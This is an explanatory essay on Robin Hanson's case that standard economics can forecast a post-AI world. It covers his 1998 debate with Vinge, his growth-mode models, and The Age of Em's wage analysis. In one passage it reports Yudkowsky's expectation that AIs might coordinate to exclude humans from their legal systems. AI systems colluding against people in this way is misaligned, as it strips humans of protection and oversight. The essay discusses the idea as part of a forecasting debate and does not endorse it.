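# Robin Hanson's case that standard social science can forecast a world after advanced AI

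## Vinge's "opaque wall" and Hanson's reply, 1993 to 1998

Robin Hanson is an American economist who studied physics and worked as an AI programmer before he earned a doctorate in social science. Since the 1990s he has argued that we can use ordinary economics and its neighbouring fields to work out a good deal about what the world would be like after very advanced AI arrived.

Hanson first made his case at length in reply to Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge used the name Singularity for the change that would follow the creation of minds more intelligent than any human, and held that people living before that change cannot know what the world will be like after it. If this unpredictability claim is true, economists cannot usefully forecast wages or cities after the Singularity. Hanson thinks it is false. In his view,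 standard social science, meaning the results that most specialists in economics, sociology, psychology and related fields already accept, would still apply, and forecasts become less clear the further ahead they look but do not become impossible at any point.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge gave the idea its best-known form at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In the written version, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought a computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network together with its users might. He also thought people might work so closely with machines that the pair counted as superhuman, or that biologists might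 improve the brain itself.

Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world over many generations. Humans can simulate the trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals. He argued that these minds could also design other minds, so each generation would produce a smarter one in less time than the last. He found the core of this argument in the work of the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion" that would begin once a machine could design better machines.

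Vinge thought more than speed would make the future opaque. He called a human mind on a fast clock "weakly" superhuman, and distinguished it from strong superhumanity. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, however fast it ran, would add up to one human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. Our notions of self, and of good and evil, assume separate and fairly fixed persons. He expected these notions to fit such beings badly, and wrote that at that point "our old models must be discarded".

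The phrase "opaque wall across the future" comes from a passage about science-fiction writers in Vinge's essay. These writers found that their most careful extrapolations now ran into "the unknowable ... soon". The more sweeping claim that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point" comes from his interview with *Wired*, Kelly's *Singular Visionary* (1995). Hanson later combined the two phrases in one sentence, which makes Vinge sound more categorical than he does in the essay. Vinge speculates freely there about what lies behind the wall, including the jobs that might remain for machines of merely human ability.

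Vinge himself made the comparison with a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry traces it to his January 1983 column in Omni magazine, where he likened the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His 1993 essay does not use the term "event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light escapes. The guest editor used it when introducing the magazine printing, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), and Vinge accepted it when an interviewer offered it to him in 2008. Orban (2024) published that conversation in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge explained "singularity" as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. This is a much weaker claim than an opaque wall, since somebody may find the more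 complicated description.

The essay also doesn't contain the goldfish comparison that became the centre of the dispute. Its animals are dogs, rabbits, robins and chimpanzees. Hanson quoted the comparison back to Vinge in 1998, and Vinge accepted it as his. In the 2008 conversation with Orban, Vinge said that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon, and that humans would be just as unable to understand superhuman minds.

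### Hanson on runaway speed

In 1998 Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, invited 34 people to examine Vinge's concept. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge answered them (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians email list, which was for people with high hopes for technology.

Hanson's own comment concedes a lot at the start. He expected a wider variety of minds within a century, among them people who had "uploaded", that is, moved their minds into computers, and then sped themselves up. He expected spurts of economic growth from this too. What he rejected was the runaway. He asked readers to picture an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter, and who does every mental task faster as its intelligence rises. If the task never gets harder, and the first improvement takes a year, the total time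 for an endless run of improvements is

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 years.

If the improvements don't get harder, intelligence becomes infinite on a fixed date. But if each improvement is 1% harder than the one before, the added difficulty exactly cancels the gain in speed, so every step takes a year and intelligence grows at a steady 1% annually. If difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows.

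Hanson thought further improvement usually gets harder, because people make the easy improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the return on further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers get better at a job more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had climbed for a century without accelerating. Software had made chip designers far more capable, but chips had kept improving at the same pace because they had become harder to design. The chip example is the closest to Vinge's scenario, since computers were already helping to make better computers, but the loop was only partial because unimproved humans still did much of the thinking.

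His second argument comes from growth economics. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year and an advance in intelligence makes many calculations cheaper. Output jumps, then goes on growing at 3% from a higher base, so a one-time gain in intelligence gives no reason to expect a higher rate of growth. This is sound for a single gain, but Vinge had in mind a long series of them, and a series of jumps close together amounts to fast growth. The growth argument therefore depends on Hanson's first argument, about difficulty. Hanson did allow that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, a trend he examined in a separate paper that year, but that process had been under way for millennia and gave no grounds for expecting a sudden break.

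On the email list, Hanson added that growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains kept the same clock speed, and that computers had since become vastly faster without much effect on growth. Hal Finney (1998), a programmer, replied that computers might do too small a share of the world's thinking to affect growth yet, but that this could change once they did most of it. Hanson answered that, even granting this, the economy might double about every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge meant. That rate is about 41% a year. The two camps were closer on speed than the words "wall" and "fog" suggest.

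Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist still in his teens, offered a calculation with more explosive growth. If computers do the research that doubles computer speed, and the first doubling takes two years, then the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hanson objected, in one of the posts he selected from the debate, that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a corresponding speedup in hardware progress. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation as an illustration of feedback, not a technical argument.

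### The goldfish

Hanson replied that Vinge's case for unknowability placed all creatures on a single scale of intelligence, with each unable to understand anything much higher up. The sciences of mind, he argued, do not support such a scale. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and compute a huge range of results, and narrow ones, which cannot. Humans became general when they acquired language. A goldfish fails to understand people mainly because it seems incapable of any abstract thought, rather than because of the size of the gap. Hanson noted that even some very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything if a person spells it out in enough detail.

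Hanson granted that the best account of future minds might need concepts nobody had yet, but he saw little reason to think that humans could not develop them, or at least follow an explanation. He pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in a few years of serious work. He also noted that groups understand things that no single member does. In his view, our vision of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a sharp horizon.

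Hanson's argument is a strong reply to the goldfish comparison, but it gives less support to forecasting. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also sent a comment, remarked that "understanding does not necessarily imply predictability". A chess player may know exactly how a program chooses its moves and still be unable to predict the next one. Hanson's argument is also mostly about whether someone could explain a new kind of mind to us, whereas a forecaster has to work before anyone can give that explanation.

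It is also possible to predict behavior without understanding the mind behind it. Finney pointed out that a butterfly understands nothing about people, yet its instinct to flee large animals lets it anticipate, well enough for its purposes, what a child with a net will do. Ants and fleas have also done well alongside humans without understanding them. So even if Vinge was right that superhuman thought would be beyond our understanding, we might still be able to predict something about how superhuman minds behave.

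Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to say that nobody could make useful predictions. He took prediction to mean giving different futures different odds, as anyone could have done before the American presidential election of 1996. Physics already narrows the possibilities, since even a very clever machine is unlikely to send a signal faster than light. But he wrote that he was not sure how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, and such forecasts often fail even in the existing society. This is awkward for Hanson, because he wants to forecast those institutions.

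The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more hopeful on this point. He wrote that if many independent agents were competing, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. Competition for resources limits what an agent can do, however it thinks. But Bostrom added in passing that he suspected there might not be many competing agents. For a world with one dominant power, he proposed working out what its makers value and assuming that they succeed in passing those values on to it.

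Yudkowsky took the opposite view. He argued that people who imagine life after the Singularity carry over assumptions from the world they know, and that those assumptions ultimately rest on evolution, on physics at the everyday scale, or on game theory among mortals. "None of these principles survive," he wrote. Superintelligent design would override what evolution had built and turn ordinary matter into computing machinery. On game theory, he mostly asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources, and more than one agent. If there would be all three, much of Bostrom's point stands. Yudkowsky too speculated about life after the Singularity, offering a series of "educated guesses" in *Singularity Analysis* (1998).

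Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" that kept clever people from thinking past a certain date, and that some of Vinge's admirers scolded anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to scold them back. Bostrom agreed, and added that if no one could anticipate the results of present actions, no one would have a reason to try to make the change go well. But another list member, Eugene Leitl (1998), argued in *Re: The Singularity* that it was dangerous to assume useful forecasts could reach across decades of dramatic growth, since they would offer only a mirage of sensible planning. Both complaints are about the effects of a belief rather than whether it is true.

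### What Vinge kept

In his written reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the idea that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but a view like Hanson's had come to seem increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He could imagine a superhuman whose conscious, deciding part was not much deeper than a person, with a vastly more complicated organisation beneath it. He called a milder thesis "still very credible", namely that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress, and less knowable.

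Hanson wrote on 7 September that this mostly satisfied him and that it was hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". He saw timing as the central issue now. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would accept that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that the same could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson thought Vinge had supported that claim with analogies but no analysis.

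On 16 September Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, reduced his position to two claims. He said that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He left everything else open, though he said he liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. About half an hour later Hanson (1998) gave up in the same thread, writing "O.K. Uncle." He complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast. This was a little harsh, as Vinge had at least argued for speed by analogy with evolution. But Vinge did rank a very sudden takeoff as the most likely outcome in his message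 without giving a reason, and he called such bets "really foolish".

Vinge never quite gave up the strong claim. Three days later, in *Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"* (1998), he again compared the coming change to the distance between a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish", and a human. At a conference, Vinge (2005) made the milder claim that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". But he told Blaschke, who interviewed him after he retired from teaching, that it was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". That wording limits the claim to people who have not gone through the change. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that those who took part in it would find it quite intelligible, and in 2008 Vinge conceded to Orban that his claim might be moot if people became smarter along the way.

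Vinge and Hanson still disagreed about how fast the change would come and how much less knowable the future would become. Hanson had good reasons to doubt the "opaque wall", but he had not yet shown that findings about human workers, buyers and firms would hold for other kinds of minds.

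## Growth modes and "Economics of the Singularity", 1998 to 2008

In September 1998 Hanson told Vinge's supporters that a gain in intelligence is not, on its own, a reason to expect faster growth. But he was also writing a paper that gave a different reason to expect it. In an email of 5 June that year, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he had pointed out that the world economy had doubled about every 15 years for roughly a century. If history was a guide, he wrote, it might switch within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years.

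He set out the argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he first circulated on 11 September 1998 and revised several times in 2000. The paper divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly constant interval, and asks what a further mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. The answer seems to have embarrassed him a little. When he emailed a new abstract to other futurists in March 2000, he headed it *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*

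### The data and the two models

Statistics on world output go back only a century or two. The economic historian Bradford DeLong had used population estimates to extend them back to a million BC. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so population is a fair guide to output. Hanson used DeLong's series but dropped the figures before 10,000 BC, which came from a single 1960 article. He added two newer estimates, of about ten thousand people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

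His simpler model adds up several economies that grow side by side:

W(t) = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

Here W(t) is world output in year t, each T is the doubling time of one mode, and each c sets that mode's initial size. A fast-growing mode can exist unnoticed for a long time because it starts out tiny. Once it overtakes the older mode, the whole economy grows at its rate.

Hanson needed four terms to get a good fit, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched nothing he could identify in history. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum makes the industrial revolution too abrupt. So he also tried a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which economists use to describe how easily one thing can replace another:

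C(x, y, a) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

In this formula, x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a sets how suddenly the new mode replaces the old. If a is 1, the total is x + y. If a is large, the total stays close to the larger of the two outputs and the transition is sudden, while if a is just above zero, the transition is slow.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum of exponentials | Doubling time, CES |
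|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unidentified | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The fitted value of *a* was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson explained the difference by arguing that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry complemented each other. Both models had an average error of just under 2%. A single accelerating curve, like those earlier writers had used, had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

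The 6.3 years in the last row needs explaining, because the world economy has never doubled that fast. In the CES formula, total growth is a weighted average of growth in the two modes, and the weight on the new one is yᵃ/(xᵃ + yᵃ). That weight reaches one half when the modes are equal in size, which the fit puts in 2020. As Hanson told a sceptical reader in March 2000, growth in the middle of a transition is only half of what it will be at the end, so a doubling time of about 15 years was what one should expect to see. (The formula gives about 14 years for the year 2000.)

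To forecast the next mode, Hanson looked at how much faster each mode had grown than the one before. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. The human hunting economy had grown about 150 times as fast as the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. If the next mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

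The precision is misleading, because the same exercise with a sum of four exponentials gives anything from about 18 days to four years, and the two models fit the past almost equally well. Hanson preferred the CES model, though it did worse on his own test. When fitted only to data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials implied that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the CES model implied 22-fold. Output in his series actually grew 37-fold.

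The date of the next transition was harder to estimate. Industry would have ended in 1976 or 1996 if it lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, and would end in 2072 if it lasted for as many as brain growth. Another way of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson wrote in the abstract of the final version that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

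### The 2008 article

Hanson reached a much larger audience in June 2008 with *Economics of the Singularity*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He redefined Vinge's term "singularity" to mean any sudden and lasting jump in the rate of economic growth, a definition that includes both the farming and industrial revolutions.

Hanson used rounder numbers in "Economics of the Singularity". The human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and every 900 years under farming, and output now doubles about every 15 years. He estimated that growth sped up about 250 times in the first jump and 60 times in the second. (Dividing 250,000 by 900 gives 278, but the hunting figure is very rough.) If another jump of this size happened, he wrote, the economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

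Hanson's range of a week to a month doesn't follow from the numbers he printed. Fifteen years is about 5,480 days, and dividing that by 250 and by 60 gives 22 and 91 days, so the range should be three weeks to three months. He was probably still thinking of the CES model. In a 2004 essay, which Finney (2004) forwarded to the Extropians list, he had written that industry was slowly approaching a "real" doubling time of about six years. Dividing six years by 250 and by 60 gives about 9 and 37 days, which is close to a week to a month. But this mixes two sets of figures, because with a six-year doubling time the jump from farming to industry is 150-fold, not 60-fold.

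His date for the next transition appears to have the same source. Hanson counted ten doublings of the economy under industry so far and noted that brains had doubled 16 times before humans appeared. He said that matching that number would put the next transition at around 2075. The six remaining doublings would take until 2098 at 15 years each, but only until about 2075 under the CES formula, in which growth is still speeding up.

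The change would be quick. If it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, Hanson wrote, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. In the 2004 essay, he had warned that people who wait to see the change before believing in it may not have time to arrange an income other than wages.

Hanson complained on his blog that the magazine had made his opening too bold. The printed version has him "expect" a break more dramatic than the farming and industrial revolutions, but his last draft said only that there "may" be one just as dramatic. He also quoted Vinge, who wrote in the same issue that the article offered "spectacular insights while avoiding much of the distracting weirdness". Vinge added that weirdness "necessarily leaks into the latter part", where Hanson describes billions of tiny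 robots living in a single skyscraper. The praise was generous, since Vinge had doubted that such forecasts were possible, but the word "necessarily" suggests he still had some doubt.

### Why it would have to be labour

The pattern in past growth rates doesn't show what could cause the next jump, so Hanson looked for a cause by asking where the economy's money goes. Improving one part of a large system brings diminishing gains to the whole, so a breakthrough confined to one sector cannot do much. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction are each a small share of a rich economy. He thought even radical nanotechnology would only make the capital used in manufacturing much cheaper, and manufacturing was then less than 10% of American output. But wages are about two thirds of all income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human workers would affect nearly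 everything.

Machines had been replacing workers for centuries without an explosion in growth, and Hanson explained this by comparing tasks to points on a landscape beside a rising sea. The high ground is work that people do much better than machines, such as gourmet cooking, and the tasks under water are the ones machines do better. As machines get cheaper or smarter, the water rises. Workers lose out when machines take over their tasks, but most tasks complement one another, so better machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of stable hands and raised the pay of machinists and car designers. Hanson thought the gains had mostly outweighed the losses up to 2008.

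He then imagined the water reaching the edge of a wide plateau, where a small rise would flood a huge number of tasks at once. He expected this if the cheapest smart machines were whole brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would. An emulation would be about as good as a person at most things, so it would become competitive at them at about the same time. He gave three reasons why growth would then speed up sharply. Factories can make a machine worker far faster than parents and schools can produce a human one, and this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing was falling much faster than the economy was growing, so the cost of machine workers would fall just as fast. Faster growth would also bring more investment in improving computers.

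Human wages depend on whether machines take over every job. Some rich people might still pay to be served by human beings, and wages for that work could rise. If machines do take over every job, most people could no longer live on what they earn. In both cases most income would go to the owners of land and of the firms that make and run the machines, and their wealth would grow about as fast as the economy. Hanson thought that even a small part of this wealth would keep humans in comfort, but this is true only of people who own some of it or receive a share. In the 2004 essay he had written more bluntly that those who had only their labour to sell "could die of starvation".

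When Finney forwarded that essay, he asked how a jump caused by uploads fitted with Hanson's other work. Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer, and that no single new technology was likely to raise growth quickly. The plateau is a partial answer, because computers had mostly helped workers rather than replacing them. But firms would still have to build the machines, power them and reorganise around them, and Hanson's picture of the sea leaves out how long that would take.

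### How the forecast moved

Hanson has continued to make this forecast but has changed both the speed and the date. In *AI Risk Again*, a 2023 blog post written after ChatGPT's release, he expected a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which the economy might double "every few months or faster".

| Date | New doubling time | When |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
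| May 2000 | Weeks, perhaps as few as two | Within a century |
| Final version of the paper, 2000 | Days | Within a century |
| 2004 | 7 to 16 days | Within about 70 years |
| 2008 | A week to a month | Around 2075 on one count |
| 2023 | A few months or faster | In the next few centuries |

Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, so the 2023 figure is close to the slow end of the range Hanson could have calculated in 2008. He also gave a reason for it that doesn't depend on history, that a fully automated factory can already produce the equivalent of itself in a few months. The change from "within a century" to "the next few centuries" is larger, and he did not explain it in the post. It means the latest forecast may not be testable within a lifetime, as the early versions were.

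### How much the pattern can support

Hanson takes what psychologists call the outside view, forecasting from how similar past cases turned out rather than modeling the present case in detail. This works best with many cases and good records, but here there are only two jumps between human economies, or three if brain growth counts. *Cold Takes*, a blog on long-run forecasting, discusses the paper in *A note on historical economic growth* and finds no very strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern. On that view, the extrapolation is "merely a best guess" about what to expect if they do.

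The data are also poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence on premodern growth and called most of it "extremely unreliable". As far as he could tell, the standard population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book. He was criticizing the economist Michael Kremer's argument that growth speeds up steadily as the economy gets bigger. But DeLong took his figures for those millennia from the same book as Kremer, and Hanson took his from DeLong, so the criticism also applies to Hanson's farming mode. For the hunting mode, Hanson had only two estimates from before 10,000 BC, which is enough to calculate an average growth rate but hardly enough to show that growth was steady. Hanson has called the data on these early periods "pretty poor".

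Garfinkel still thought that Hanson's series of exponentials was the neatest alternative to steady acceleration. In the discussion below his post, he wrote that he found it more likely that growth in each early era was irregular, with a rough upper limit. If so, there were real jumps in how fast growth could be, but the factors of 144 and 246 don't measure them.

Others doubt that there were separate modes at all. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single equation to world output since 10,000 BC. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, it is

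growth rate = s·yᴮ

where y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth keeps accelerating, and output reaches infinity on a finite date. Roodman's preferred estimate of B was 0.55, with a median date of 2047 for the explosion. He did not take the infinity literally. He read it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

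Roodman's own curve underestimates output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and it predicts more acceleration since 1960 than has occurred. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Roodman accepted that growth may well have sped up in episodes. But he pointed out that this doesn't make future growth any less explosive. If Hanson is right about the next mode, the one after it could arrive within days, with output doubling in seconds, which would again be something like a singularity in the mathematical sense.

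With the values Hanson fitted in May 2000, the CES formula in his model implies that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. By Roodman's figures, it doubled. DeLong's series includes an allowance for better and more varied goods, which Roodman leaves out, but adding this allowance to Roodman's figures at DeLong's average rate raises the growth only to about 2.3-fold. Hanson's forecasts of a doubling time of one or two weeks depend on growth approaching a six-year doubling time, and so far there is no sign of that.

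Yudkowsky's objection to the method itself goes back to the 1998 debate, when he denied that anyone could draw conclusions about a self-improving AI from the way evolution had produced brains. He argued that the two processes work differently, so a trend in one need not continue in the other. Hanson asked what he based his conclusions on, if not other cases in which intelligence had grown. Yudkowsky replied that he had designed the AI and could explain how he thought it would work.

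Later, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis". One critic had put the Singularity in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which have supposedly always been wrong, and concluded that it would not happen. Hanson put it in the class of jumps between growth modes and concluded that something very large probably would happen. Both were taking an outside view, and the method does not determine which class is right. Hanson answered that he had never offered the projection as the last word and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's detailed arguments. He saw inside and outside views as the ends of a scale, and thought the important question was how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are.

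That is a fair defence of Hanson, but it means that the growth record is not enough to support the forecast by itself. The record does make it hard to insist that growth will stay at about 3% for good, since the rate has changed enormously before. Tom Davidson likewise argued, in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another increase in the rate. Hanson needs his argument about labour to explain what would cause such an increase.

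Growth theory gives that argument considerable support. Roodman showed that if output feeds back into everything that produces it, including people and technology, then steady growth is very unlikely and acceleration is normal. Recently, people have stopped turning extra wealth into larger families, which weakens this feedback. Machines that can do people's work would restore it, since a richer economy could build more of them. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) and found that standard models often predict explosive growth by default once AI can replace labour on most or all tasks. The result held with and without increasing returns to scale, and with delays in investment. They also thought that regulation might be enough to prevent such growth.

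These economists consider slower growth than Hanson did. Davidson's report examines growth of about 30% a year, which would double the economy roughly every two and a half years. He listed serious objections even to that rate, including that no part of the economy has grown so fast and that automation may have limits. The second objection is a problem for Hanson on his own terms. If some necessary tasks can't be automated, his law of diminishing returns implies that improving all the others will help the economy as a whole less and less.

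## The Age of Em and its method, 2008 to 2016

Although Hanson's case for faster growth depends on machines that can replace workers, it hardly depends on what sort of minds they have. Forecasting how those machines would live, work together or govern themselves requires knowing much more about their minds. In December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, about whether economists can say anything useful about minds unlike ours.

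Yudkowsky complained that Hanson filled his analyses with "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only more numerous and cheaper to build, teach and run. He asked what would happen once somebody opened the boxes and began changing the designs. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), he explained that he distrusted generalisations from human experience alone because human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. In his view, predicting that aliens will have no sense of humour only means predicting that they fall outside that part. One reader objected that useful traits tend to recur, so some human traits may be less peculiar than they look.

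Hanson answered in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (2008) that economists were used to the opposite complaint, that the agents in their models are too unlike real people. ("Homo economicus" is a nickname for the perfectly rational, selfish person of economic theory.) Unless they have a reason to be more realistic, economists assume that people are identical, live forever, know everything and never make a mistake. Physicists similarly ignore friction, and the skill lies in knowing which false assumptions would mislead in a given case. Hanson concluded that nothing in a typical economic model shows whether its agents are people or AIs. But he thought economists should allow for minds that can copy themselves, run at different speeds, trade parts with one another, or show their inner workings to prove they are honest.

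In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that AIs are more like economic agents than humans are. But he thought Hanson had left out an AI's ability to enlarge its own brain and redesign its software, which would bring much steeper gains than extra speed or copies. Hanson replied that economists have many models of how products improve, and that parts of minds would be products too. The two had been debating how easily anyone could improve those parts. Hanson's reply is fair, but Yudkowsky also expected AIs to have no trouble coordinating to exclude humans from their legal systems. This is harder to fit into Hanson's models, because supply and demand gives definite forecasts only when many parties compete.

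An economist can derive a wage or an interest rate from such stark models, but nothing about friendship, religion or what makes a good boss.

### Why Hanson chose brain emulations

Hanson already had a scenario that required less guesswork about minds. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he compared our view of the future to a fog but made an exception for a world of whole brain emulations, which he later called "ems".

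In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, a conversation with Andy Fitch, Hanson compared making an em to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can write an emulator that makes the new machine look like the old one, and the program then runs without anyone knowing how it works. Emulating a brain would take cheap computers, a detailed scan, and a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, but not an understanding of how the brain thinks.

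An em would get angry, fall in love and compete for status, because the person it came from did. When the science writer John Horgan asked where an AI's desires would come from, Hanson said in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that programmers can write desires into ordinary software, but that ems would inherit theirs from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". This inheritance let him use psychology and sociology as well as economics.

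In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson asked his audience to treat an emulation as "a big opaque black box" that one can only use or not use. He assumed that people would not understand brains well enough to take them apart and recombine them, at least in the early period he wanted to describe, but he didn't claim that this period would last.

Ems would differ from typical humans, though, because firms would scan people who were unusually able, conscientious and adaptable. Firms would also put the ems in circumstances no human has known. Hanson told Fitch that he had "really struggled" with how ems would feel about their relationship to copies of themselves, since no present relationship is much like that.

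### The method

In a 2009 chapter, *The economics of brain emulations*, Hanson complained that technologists foresee new machines in some detail but then rely on "amateur intuitions about the social world" to guess their effects. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) was meant to do better. In it, he assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", are cheap to make, and applies one accepted result after another to a world that contains them. For other details, he picks the most likely value or a simple one that makes the analysis easier. He assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, that engineers can make only small changes ("tweaks") to minds, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. He then combines the results into one self-consistent scenario.

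Hanson describes this world after it has settled down, because an equilibrium is easier to analyse than a transition. He assumes light regulation, without recommending it, because economists predict best where supply and demand operate freely, and because it is hard to judge an intervention without knowing what would happen in its absence. He told Fitch that this was like looking for keys under the lamppost, which is what theorists usually do. People normally tell that joke against the person searching, and the weakness is real here, because a convenient assumption may not be a likely one.

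Hanson's passage on the length of an em's working session, which the blogger Scott Alexander quoted in *Book Review* (2016), illustrates his method. Mental fatigue lowers a person's performance by about 0.1% a minute, and rest restores it at about 1% a minute, so a worker needs roughly one minute of rest for every ten of work, with a break every hour or two. Ems have human brains and should tire in the same way, so Hanson expects employers to design many tasks to take about an hour. When nobody fully understands why people do something, such as swearing, he assumes that ems will keep doing it.

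Hanson told Fitch that he almost never combined several of these details to reach a further conclusion. This was wise, because if five independent claims are each 80% likely, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three.

Hanson's book forecasts what would follow if cheap ems arrived before other human-level AI, and its reasoning could be sound even if they never do. He told Horgan that the scenario "may not happen", but that if the future is worth a hundred books, any scenario with at least a 1% chance is worth one. His own odds were much higher. He expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10% whether or not they held. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, those figures imply about a one in three chance that they hold. According to MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he told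 a seminar at MIT that if another great transition lies ahead, ems are "a good guess" for its source.

### How wages fall

Hanson worked out the central economic result in 1994. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living, perhaps even after repaying a loan for its new brain and body. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, so she keeps agreeing until the wage falls to the lowest she would accept. Hanson pointed out that even if most uploads refused, a few willing ones would be enough to bring the wage down.

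He later gave the wage for each type of job as a sum of three terms, in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete

As an invented example, suppose a computer that can run an em costs $1 an hour to rent and power, and human contract lawyers charge $50 an hour. Training an em as a lawyer costs $1 million, but if 10,000 copies each work 10,000 hours, training adds one cent to the cost of each hour.

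At first Ann is the only em lawyer, and her copies agree not to undercut one another, so they can charge nearly $50 an hour. Then a company scans Ben, who is just as good. Ann won't work for less than $5 and Ben won't work for less than $3, so Ben's copies take all the work by charging $4.99. Cara is scanned next. She would accept $1.50, but she only has to undercut Ben, so she charges $2.99. If a fourth lawyer will work for $2, Cara has to drop to $1.99, which is about twice the cost of the hardware. The formula refers to two ems because the cheapest can always charge almost as much as the second cheapest would accept.

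Clients would buy far more legal work at these prices. But the extra demand can't hold wages up for long, because firms can make as many lawyers as they have computers to run them on. Differences in ability would affect wages more. If Cara worked twice as fast as everyone else, she could charge about twice as much per hour.

The more people are scanned, the more likely it is that several of them are both excellent at a given job and willing to do it for low pay. Hanson estimated that with 1,000 scanned humans competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks available, almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its utilities. The numbers are rough, but the argument that wages would fall does not depend on them.

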